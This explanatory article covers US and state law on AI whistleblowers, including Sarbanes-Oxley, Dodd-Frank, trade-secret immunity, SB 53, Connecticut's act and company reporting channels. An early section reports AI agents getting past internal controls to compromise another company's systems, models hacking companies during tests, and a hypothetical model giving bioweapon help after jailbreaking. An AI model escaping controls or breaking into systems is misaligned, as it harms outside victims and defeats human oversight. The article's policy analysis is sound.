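# Where AI whistleblowers can report when no regulator oversees frontier AI safety

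## Why employees of AI companies ask where they can report

A whistleblower is someone who works in or for an organisation and reports wrongdoing or danger there to someone who might act on it. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide for lawmakers, describes the standard case as an employee who notices that the employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. Many cases differ. The whistleblower may be a contractor, the conduct may be dangerous but legal, and the information may go to a manager or a newspaper instead of the government.

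The recipient is the person or body who receives the whistleblower's information. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* sorts recipients into the employer, government bodies such as the sector's regulator, and the public, which usually means the press. An internal channel is a route to the employer through a manager, a compliance office or the board. Public disclosure means giving the information to the press or directly to the public. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, threats or other punishment by the employer for making a report. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation.

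Legal protection for whistleblowers mostly comes after retaliation, when an employee can typically sue or complain to a government agency and may win money or the old job back. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has legislated one industry at a time, covering nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010, as Luskin recounts in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. It has not yet passed such a law for AI.

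### What staff can see

A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider family of "foundation models", which take a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can then run many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable of these. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

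AI companies do much of their work in private. A company trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities, may use it internally, and decides whether to release it and with what safeguards. Many of the worst risks could appear long before a release, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, and staff may be the only people able to notice them. Staff may also be the only ones who can tell whether the company is keeping its voluntary safety promises.

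In a hypothetical case from LawAI, a company's internal tests show that a model, after a little "jailbreaking" (prompting that gets round its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. The employee who ran the tests knows what the model can do, but the public does not.

Some dangerous AI behaviour becomes public without a whistleblower. In July 2026 OpenAI said its AI agents had got past internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic has reported that Claude models hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. Those incidents had outside victims who could, in principle, notice a break-in, but there is no such victim when an alarming test result affects nobody outside the company.

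Advocates of whistleblower laws often point to fraud to show how much insiders contribute. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite a finding that whistleblowers surface 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits surface only 16.5%. Luskin attributes around 70% of the US government's civil fraud recoveries from 1987 to 2023, or nearly $53 billion, to whistleblower tips. But fraud is illegal, and agencies are responsible for pursuing it. An employee worried about a frontier model often has no agency to report to that can enforce a law against the problem, so these figures don't show what that employee could achieve.

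### Federal law in late 2026

No single federal law is aimed at the companies developing the most capable AI systems. These companies also have no general federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour, alarming new capabilities or deceptive conduct that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to a September 2026 explainer on CNA, the Singapore news site.

Some general laws apply to AI companies. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to give notice when certain kinds of personal data leak. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes false claims about its safeguards. If an AI system did something that would be a crime if a person did it, federal prosecutors could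 argue that its developer recklessly or knowingly allowed it.

In September 2026, President Trump said that existing authorities already give the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). He has a point about companies that lie to customers or break into computers. But most of these powers apply only after a breach, a false statement, a loss to investors or a crime. The employee in LawAI's example has a test result and a release date, but may have no evidence that any of these has happened.

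Bills in Congress would change this. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), this official could license independent organisations to assess AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the bill would also require developers to report incidents and undergo audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use in response to "an imminent catastrophic risk".

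None of this is law. In mid-September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, which makes federal oversight more likely but does not make a statute likely. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points to the president's veto and the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. In the meantime, House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier companies to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, but no federal statute requires the companies to comply. Lawmakers also have not settled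 who in Congress should handle AI. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own territory.

### A missing rule and a missing regulator

The phrase "AI is unregulated" conflates two problems that hurt a whistleblower in different ways.

Many whistleblower laws protect only reports of a violation, and Ganz and Koch point out that where no law exists, there is no violation to report. California's general statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, is strong by American standards, yet it would not cover LawAI's bioweapons tester unless the company had broken some law or regulation.

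Without a regulator, nobody has jurisdiction over frontier AI safety, meaning legal authority that includes the power to investigate or order changes. An employee may be fully protected and still find that reporting changes nothing, because the official who reads the report cannot demand the test results or delay the release. Ganz and Koch think that an agency with the power to act on reports is as important as whistleblower protections.

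The two problems can occur separately, as a few cases show.

| What the employee reports | Does it break a federal rule? | Can a federal body act? |
|---|---|---|
| A railway company ignores a federal safety rule | Yes | Yes, the railway safety regulator |
| An AI agent breaks into another company's computers | Possibly, if prosecutors can tie the developer to the crime | Prosecutors can, after the event |
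| An AI company hides a known weakness while advertising its safeguards | Probably, as a deceptive practice | The FTC can, over the deception |
| Tests show serious help with biological weapons and the company releases the model anyway | Not clearly | No body with clear authority over the release |

The last row troubles safety staff most, and it lacks both a rule and a regulator. Congress tends to create the two together, in a statute that sets duties and gives an agency the job of enforcing them and filling in the detail, so without a statute both are usually missing.

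Lawmakers can protect employees who report AI dangers without creating a new place to report them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of a poorly handled danger even if the company had broken no law, but it relies on existing recipients. The Senate bill was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A legislature could also name a competent authority, a public body that the law appoints to receive reports on a subject and follow them up. A looser arrangement is a designated recipient, a body that the law chooses to receive reports about AI danger whether or not it also regulates AI. One candidate is an AI safety institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, usually without power to regulate it.

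### The "Right to Warn" letter

Employees had described both problems two years earlier in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024. Thirteen current and former staff of frontier AI companies signed it, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, all formerly of OpenAI, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

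The immediate background was a dispute over OpenAI's exit paperwork. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts, or give up their vested equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk. After press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms from future contracts, but LawAI notes that the law that had allowed OpenAI to impose them did not change.

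The signatories' complaint went further than one contract. Confidentiality agreements, they wrote, stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Ordinary whistleblower protections did not help, because those protections focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

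1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. To support open criticism, and let staff take their concerns to those same recipients or to the public, so long as trade secrets stay protected.
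4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept. Transformer reports that executives fear leaving staff free to release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. LawAI favours new protections, but warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of the rival's employees, and that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it.

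The signatories tried to address this worry by accepting that concerns should first go through an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they said, staff should remain free to go to the public.

That bargain is reasonable in principle, but it depends on recipients who can handle the reports. The board existed, but it sits inside the company. The signatories named no particular regulator or independent organisation, and they complained in the same letter that there was no effective government oversight. They were also asking for promises from companies, which are much weaker than a legal right.

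Some insiders still take their warnings straight to the public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade". As WLRN and Reuters describe it, he was warning about the whole enterprise rather than reporting a particular act. It is hard to think of an existing office that would have been responsible for receiving such a warning.

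### What insiders know about reporting

There is little evidence on how many employees know where they could report a concern, and most of it comes from one non-profit, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports whistleblowers and campaigns for stronger protections.

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier companies, and concluded that "a large share" did not know of or did not understand their company's internal reporting system. Its campaign page, *AI Companies*, gives no sample size or percentage for this finding. The page quotes one insider who admitted to being "not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures" and found it uncomfortable to ask. Another expected a report to bring subtle consequences rather than dismissal. According to a former insider, managers were automatically notified when an employee had taken the training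 on internal whistleblowing, which would discourage some people from even learning how to report.

Before choosing where to report, insiders must also judge whether a concern is well founded, and *Launching Third Opinion*, by AIWI (then called OAISIS), explains that they often struggle to do so. Few people may understand the technical point, there is little precedent for what is acceptable, and confidentiality agreements make it risky to ask an outside expert. AIWI spoke to more than 50 people in the field over about a year, in informal conversations rather than a survey, before it launched a service that puts anonymous questions to outside experts.

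People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity are not a random sample of AI staff. They may be more worried than their colleagues, or better informed about procedures, so the direction of the bias is unclear. The interview finding also concerns reporting inside the company, so it does not show how many employees could name a government office that would take their report.

AIWI may produce a better study. It has developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the university's ethics board has approved it. The questions cover what concerns people might raise, what holds them back, how they weigh a concern and which channels they know or use. Since respondents don't have to name their employer, AIWI plans to screen out impostors through its recruitment methods, checks for inconsistent answers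 and trivia that only staff would know. AIWI says it will publish a report, but its survey page doesn't give any results or the number of respondents.

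## How to tell whether a report to a given recipient is protected

An employee who has found an office that might take a report still has to work out whether the law protects a report made there. In an invented case close to LawAI's bioweapons example, a safety engineer works for a frontier developer in California. She is an employee, not a contractor, and her job is to test new models for dangerous abilities. After one test, she is convinced that an unreleased model would, with a little jailbreaking, seriously help someone trying to kill many people. The company knows the result and plans to release the model anyway.

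In version A of the case, the company breaks no law. In version B, it has also published a statement that the test found no serious danger, which the engineer knows is false. In either version, she could be wrong about the danger, since her test might be flawed or other experts might read the result differently.

Whether the law protects her depends as much on whom she tells as on what she tells them. It might protect her if she describes the test to a federal investigator, but not if she gives the same description to a friend at another AI company.

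### Why the law limits recipients

Congress wrote most whistleblower protections for private-sector workers to help an existing agency enforce its rules. Among LawAI's examples, the Federal Railroad Safety Act protects railway workers who report breaches of federal railway safety law, and the Food Safety Modernization Act gives similar protection to staff of food companies. A third example, the Occupational Safety and Health Act, forbids employers to punish workers for complaining to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency. The statutes for nuclear power, airlines and Wall Street also support existing agencies.

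According to Luskin, agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces securities law, use whistleblowers' information to find misconduct they would not have fully uncovered alone. If whistleblower protection exists to get information to an enforcer, there is little reason to protect a report to someone who can't enforce anything.

Confidentiality is another reason to keep the list of recipients short. Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, explains in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that government officials must by law protect trade secrets and lawyers have duties of confidentiality, so an employee can confide in either without much commercial harm to an innocent company. A friend at a rival company has no such duty. LawAI suggests that if AI companies worry that their secrets will leak,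 a legislature could protect only reports to a designated office or hotline that can handle them securely.

A short list of protected recipients can also give the employer a chance to correct the problem. Many laws protect a report to a supervisor, who may be able to fix the problem faster than any agency could. Luskin expects that protecting such reports would strengthen AI companies' risk management.

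An engineer can misread a test in good faith, but a specialist can check her claim before it damages anyone's reputation. The False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government, allows for such a check. According to Menell, the whistleblower files the complaint under seal, and the government investigates before the company receives it.

All this assumes a working agency. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) expect that by default California would have no clear chain of command for processing AI disclosures or passing them to decision-makers. Important information could then go unused. Ganz and Koch add that an agency cannot evaluate these disclosures without technical AI expertise, and that the belief that nobody will act is the main deterrent to whistleblowers.

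The reply is strong, but it doesn't defeat every reason for a short list. An office with no power over AI companies can still keep a secret, and it can screen out mistakes if it has the right experts. But it can't make a reluctant company change course unless it has quick access to someone with that power. So the absence of a regulator is a good argument for adding trustworthy recipients to the list, but a much weaker one for protecting reports to anyone.

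### The four questions

Whether a particular law protects a particular report depends on four questions:

1. Does the law cover this person?
2. Does it cover the content of the report?
3. Does it list this recipient?
4. Did the person reasonably believe what she reported?

If the answer to any of the four questions is no, that law won't protect the report, although another might. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud, is a good statute to practise on because one paragraph of the U.S. Code contains all four answers.

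Section 806 protects employees of companies that have registered securities under federal securities law or must file reports with the SEC. It also protects employees of subsidiaries whose finances appear in such a company's consolidated accounts, and employees of nationally recognised credit rating organisations. Whether it covers an AI developer's employees depends on the company's status under securities law.

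Some other laws exclude independent contractors and volunteers. LawAI considers this unwise for AI because outside testers may be among the first to notice a new danger. SB 53 has its own category, covered employees, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

Finding dangers is the engineer's job, and Ganz and Koch warn that employers may argue that a safety researcher who reported a risk was "merely doing their job" and so was not whistleblowing. Legislators can rule that argument out, as Congress did in the 2009 economic stimulus law. That law protects employees of organisations that received stimulus money, and it expressly includes disclosures "made in the ordinary course of an employee's duties" (Congressional Research Service, *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes*).

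Section 806 covers reports of mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, and breaches of any federal law on fraud against shareholders. A dangerous test result is not on that list, so the content of version A does not qualify. Version B might qualify if the false statement deceived investors.

Some statutes protect reports of danger even where nobody has broken a law, and Bullock and Arnold collect examples. Federal employees are protected when they report what they reasonably believe is evidence of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and railway workers are protected when they report a hazardous safety or security condition in good faith. Illinois uses wording similar to the federal employees' standard to protect employees in general. New York's Labor Law section 740 also covers dangers to public health and safety, unlike California's section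 1102.5.

Protection could also depend on whether a company broke its own safety policy. Luskin wants federal law to protect employees who report that an AI company has ignored its internal safety protocols, and cites OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni. Bullock and Arnold object to protecting reports of danger only when the company has broken its own policy, since companies would then have a reason to write weaker policies. A law could satisfy both positions by protecting reports of policy breaches and also reports of serious danger, whether or not a policy was broken.

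**The recipient.** Section 806 lists three kinds:

- a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency;
- any member or committee of Congress;
- a person with supervisory authority over the employee, or someone else working for the employer who has authority to investigate, discover or end misconduct.

The list includes any federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, even one that neither regulates the company nor is responsible for the particular fraud. It doesn't include state attorneys general, outside AI experts or newspapers, and it includes a colleague only if that colleague has the authority to do something about the misconduct. The stimulus law's longer list includes inspectors general (the internal watchdogs of federal agencies), the Comptroller General (who heads Congress's audit office), and state regulators and law enforcement.

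Under section 806, the employee must reasonably believe that the conduct is one of the listed violations, but she can be wrong and keep her protection. Ganz and Koch recommend asking whether a reasonable person with similar expertise, in equivalent circumstances, would believe the same. For the engineer, that person would be another safety engineer looking at the same test. This standard helps her when the danger is real but hard for outsiders to see, though it counts against her if a competent colleague would have spotted at once that the test was faulty.

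Her belief must also be about the kind of violation covered by the law she relies on. An engineer who is certain that the model is dangerous, but has no view on whether anyone committed fraud, does not meet section 806's test. Some other laws, including Illinois's, require a good-faith belief, which emphasizes the employee's honesty.

If all four answers are favourable, the employee has a claim. Under section 806, she has 180 days from the retaliation, or from when she learned of it, to complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the secretary has not reached a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, and she has not caused the delay in bad faith, she can take the case to federal court and have a jury hear it. If she wins, she can get her job back with the same seniority, back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The company cannot use an employment contract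 to make her give up these rights or take the dispute to private arbitration.

An employee whom no statute covers may still be protected in many states, where courts forbid employers to fire someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. Firing someone for whistleblowing that serves public safety often counts as such a violation. But even a lawyer will often struggle to predict whether a court will apply this doctrine, LawAI cautions, which makes it a poor basis for deciding whether to risk a career.

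### The man who told only his managers

Whether a report is protected can depend on who receives it, as Paul Somers, an employee of Digital Realty Trust, learned. According to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis*, he told senior management that his supervisor had eliminated internal controls in violation of Sarbanes-Oxley. He said the company fired him for it.

Section 806 protects that kind of internal report, but Somers did not use it. Seven months after the alleged retaliation, when its 180-day deadline had passed, he sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 Wall Street reform law. Vanatko, a Congressional Research Service lawyer, explains in *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) that Dodd-Frank let employees go straight to federal court, gave them longer to do so than Section 806 did, and allowed them to recover double back pay.

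Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives the SEC information about a securities violation, and Somers had not told the SEC anything. He argued that Dodd-Frank must still protect internal reports, because another of its clauses forbids retaliation against a "whistleblower" for disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, and Sarbanes-Oxley protects internal reports. An SEC rule and most of the courts that had considered the question supported his reading, and he won in the federal appeals court that covers California.

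In February 2018 the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 against Somers in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*. Congress had defined "whistleblower", and the courts had to follow that definition. The government and Somers had complained that protection for an internal report would now depend on whether the employee also happened to tell the SEC. The Court did not find this strange, because it thought Congress wanted to encourage people to "tell the SEC". The other clause would still protect an employee who reported to both the company and the SEC and suffered retaliation for the internal report.

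Protection can also depend on when someone reports. As SCOTUSblog explains, even auditors and lawyers who must report internally get Dodd-Frank's protection only if they go to the SEC before their employer retaliates.

The Court thought that reporting both internally and to the SEC was common. It cited SEC data showing that about 80% of the people who received whistleblower awards in 2016 had first reported internally. But everyone in that group eventually went to the SEC, so the figure can't show how many employees report only to a manager. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, says most whistleblowers report to managers and compliance programmes. Its chairman, Stephen Kohn, called the ruling "devastating" and said it could harm more than 90% of corporate fraud retaliation cases. Kohn represents whistleblowers, and his figure is a claim about possible effects rather than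 a measurement.

The ruling may also discourage employees from giving their employer a chance to correct the problem. The US Chamber of Commerce had supported the narrow definition, expecting it to spare companies some expensive lawsuits. But Vanatko notes that employees who know they need to report to the SEC for full protection may go there first, and the company would then lose the chance to deal with the matter privately.

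AI employees should read a statute's definition of a whistleblower as carefully as its list of recipients, and checking more than one statute can help. Somers had reported to someone on Sarbanes-Oxley's list, and he might have had a claim under that law if he had filed it in time.

### Trade secrets

A whistleblower needs protection from legal action as well as from dismissal. The engineer's test results may be trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that the company makes reasonable efforts to protect. Her employer could sue her for disclosing them, and in some cases she could face criminal charges.

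Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given whistleblowers immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). The immunity applies when a person discloses a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or, directly or indirectly, to a federal, state or local official, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". It also covers trade secrets disclosed in court documents filed under seal.

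The U.S. Code treats contractors and consultants as employees for this immunity. Someone who sues over retaliation can give the trade secret to a lawyer and use it in the case, as long as it stays under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy document on reporting violations. An employer that does neither can still sue an employee who did not receive the notice, but it cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from that employee.

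Congress changed the recipient rule at the same time. The older text allowed reports to a government body only if that body had "lawful authority with respect to that violation". The current text has no such condition, so an employee who suspects a violation no longer has to work out which office has jurisdiction before sharing a secret in confidence. This helps in AI safety, where so little jurisdiction is settled.

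But Congress still required a suspected violation. In version B of the engineer's case, she can take the test result to a lawyer or an official to report what she suspects is unlawful deception. In version A she suspects no violation, so the immunity doesn't apply even if she speaks in confidence to a government expert on biological weapons. Courts have recognised a limited public-policy exception to trade secret law, but Menell calls its existence, scope and requirements uncertain.

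The immunity has other gaps. It blocks trade secret claims but doesn't prohibit the company from firing her. It doesn't expressly cover claims for breach of contract, so a company might still try to enforce a nondisclosure agreement. It also doesn't protect someone who obtains documents unlawfully, such as by opening files without authorisation.

An employee also cannot count on getting a lawsuit dismissed early. In 2016 Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurer Unum, removed several boxes of documents and a laptop from its offices after the company's lawyers had interviewed him in an internal investigation. He returned the laptop, gave the documents to his own lawyer and asked for legal advice on Unum's compliance with a regulatory settlement. Unum sued him. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the trade secret claims because there were not yet enough facts to determine what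 Loftus had taken or why. The judge also ordered Loftus and his lawyer to hand the documents to the court, destroy their copies and give nothing to third parties without permission.

Menell thinks the judge got the law backwards. He argues that an immunity should end a case before the employee has to pay for a defence, and that the company should have to produce evidence of an improper purpose. His argument is persuasive, since a whistleblower who must first get through a long lawsuit has gained much less than Congress intended. In 2018 a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed trade secret claims because of the immunity, apparently for the first time, according to Mondaq's *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity*. But rulings by two trial judges do not bind a court in California.

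The table compares the three laws.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley section 806 | Dodd-Frank, after *Digital Realty* | Trade-secret immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Listed kinds of fraud and breaches of SEC rules | Violations of securities law | A suspected violation of any law |
| Recipient | A federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, Congress, a supervisor or an internal investigator | The SEC, before the retaliation | An official at any level of government, or a lawyer, in confidence |
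| Benefit to the employee | Job back, back pay with interest, other losses | Direct access to court, double back pay | No liability under trade secret law |

### Three ways to fail

People often say that a whistleblower "has nowhere to go". That can mean several things, and each needs a different remedy.

A report can be unprotected because its recipient is not on the law's list. This happened to Somers, who reported to his managers, because Dodd-Frank did not count them as recipients. Section 806 would likewise not protect the engineer for taking her test to an independent AI expert, even if the company had plainly committed fraud. An employee can often solve this problem by reporting to a listed recipient instead or as well, and a legislature can solve it by adding recipients to the list.

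In other cases the law lists the recipient but doesn't cover the content of the report. Version A is the clearest example. Section 806 lists federal agencies, members of Congress and the engineer's own supervisor, but it wouldn't protect her report to any of them, because a dangerous model is not a fraud. She needs a law that protects reports of danger, as SB 53 does for some catastrophic risks. She might also recheck the facts for a violation she had missed, though she would have to reasonably believe there was one.

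In the third failure, the report is protected but the recipient has no power to act. Suppose the fraud in version B falls under section 806, and the engineer describes it to a member of Congress. The law protects her, but the member cannot order the company to delay the release. Rewording the report or lengthening the list of recipients would not fix this, because somebody needs legal authority over the release itself.

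The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would deal with the first two problems far better than the third. Its protection for reports of poorly handled dangers could cover version A, and Luskin lists many permitted recipients: most federal regulatory and law enforcement agencies, the attorney general, Congress, supervisors and company compliance programmes. The Act would not give any of these recipients new power over the model.

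Version B can look safer than it is for the same reason. An agency with power over deceptive statements could investigate the company's claim about the test, and might well punish the company. But punishing the deception wouldn't necessarily remove the danger, because the company could correct its statement, pay a penalty and still release the model on schedule.

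## Reporting inside the company

The company that built the model is the only recipient that can certainly stop its release. It already has the test results and can delay a launch without anyone's permission.

California protects reports to much the same people inside a company as Sarbanes-Oxley does. Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees who report lawbreaking to a person with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Lawmakers amended the section to cover "internal complaints" explicitly, according to *Request for Judicial Notice* (2021), a filing in the state's supreme court.

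The California Legislature's *SB 53* adds protection for reports of catastrophic risk, but it covers reports to fewer people inside the company than section 1102.5 does. A colleague with authority to investigate must also be a covered employee, whose own job includes handling the risk of critical safety incidents. The head of a safety team would qualify, but a company lawyer or human resources officer might not. Section 1102.5 could still protect a report of lawbreaking to that lawyer or officer.

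### SB 53's anonymous channel

SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet that definition as of 26 January 2026. That count depends on what companies disclose about their training runs and may have grown since. Smaller frontier developers don't have to provide an anonymous channel, but the law still forbids them to punish a covered employee for a protected report to her manager.

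A covered employee can use the channel to report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules. The company must tell her every month how its investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers (senior executives) and directors (board members). If she has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share them with that person.

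The quarterly report makes it harder for a middle manager to keep a warning from the board. The Institute for Law & AI considers it the channel's most important feature, because directors can see both what worries employees and how the company responds. But a company could receive the engineer's report in January, launch the model in February and tell the board in March without missing the quarterly deadline.

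The law calls for a "reasonable" process but doesn't define the word. It also doesn't specify who should run the channel or how they should keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for breaking its whistleblower rules. The Institute doubts that a fine this small would deter a company with revenue in the hundreds of millions.

### Good faith and reasonable cause

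A covered employee can use the anonymous channel as long as she believes "in good faith" that her information shows a danger or a violation. But SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it, which depends on her evidence as well as her honesty.

The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone with an honest but poorly supported concern can therefore use the channel properly and still have no retaliation claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes her. Her only protection is her anonymity. The engineer can reduce this risk by repeating the test or writing down why she trusts the result before she reports it.

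There is a case for the stricter standard when an employee takes an accusation outside the company, because a mistake there can damage an innocent employer. The case is weaker for an internal report, which the company's own experts can check in private. Lawmakers could protect every good-faith report made through the channel with little burden on employers, and employees would no longer have to guess how a court would judge their evidence.

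### What the companies have published

OpenAI has published more than its competitors. It released a three-page policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, contractors and interns. It separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns", a category for any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions, but they can go to its Compliance team or an anonymous "Integrity Line" at any time. Compliance runs the line and can exchange messages with reporters without learning their names.

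OpenAI handles misconduct reports and safety concerns very differently. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, Compliance consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can pass the concern to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the right people have already dealt with it. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation". It sets no deadline and promises only to follow up and to tell the reporter when the review has ended.

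OpenAI defines good faith as a "reasonable belief" that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. This is stricter than requiring only honesty, but much easier to satisfy than SB 53's test, since the employee doesn't need grounds to expect a catastrophe.

The whistleblower charity AIWI found in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of the charity's 13 recommendations. It found no commitment to SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors, and no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do these things without a written commitment. AIWI also doubts that employees could enforce OpenAI's promise not to retaliate. Most US technology companies keep the right to dismiss staff at will, and courts usually enforce an internal policy only if it explicitly creates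 legal rights.

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. AIWI notes that other misconduct is covered by policies Anthropic had not made public. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, and outside research partners can apparently use it too. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other routes for employees: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. As Anthropic describes it, the anonymous channel does not clearly cover an employee's concern that a model is dangerous even though the company has followed its scaling policy.

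Other companies have published much less. Google DeepMind had no public policy of its own in November 2025, although Google's code of conduct lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation, according to *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies. xAI told the institute that it had a private policy and, when asked why it was private, answered only that it "applies to xAI employees" (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). In late January 2026, AIWI still listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that had not published their policies.

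Companies have little reason to keep their internal reporting policies secret, because these procedures don't reveal how a model works. But AIWI's founder told Transformer that one AI company, which he declined to name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish these policies.

### Connecticut's law

Connecticut became the second state to require an internal channel for reporting AI risks when its governor signed a broad AI law in May 2026. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) gives large frontier developers until 1 January 2027 to set one up. The act follows SB 53 closely, including its mismatch between good faith and reasonable cause, but some differences matter to someone about to file a report.

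| | SB 53 | Connecticut's act | OpenAI's 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report anonymously | Covered employees | Covered employees | Employees, contractors and interns |
| Subject of the report | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | Catastrophic risk | Any harm from OpenAI's technology, or misconduct |
| Updates to the reporter | Every month | "Reasonable updates" | For safety concerns, notice when the review ends |
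| Reports to directors | At least quarterly | At least quarterly | When Compliance thinks it appropriate |
| Executives accused of wrongdoing | No duty to share the report with them | The company must not share it with them | Conflict check for misconduct reports only |

Connecticut forbids the company to show a report to the executives accused in it, whereas SB 53 only removes the duty to show it to them.

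The Connecticut act is weaker in other respects. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out a model that evades human control, which SB 53 and an earlier draft of the act, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2026), both include. The final act still covers employees who manage the risk of losing control of a model. But if one of them reports that a model might escape, the report qualifies only if the escape could lead to a listed harm, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. CBIA, the Connecticut business association, said in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that it had worked with lawmakers to limit the whistleblower provisions, though it's not clear whether it sought the narrower definition.

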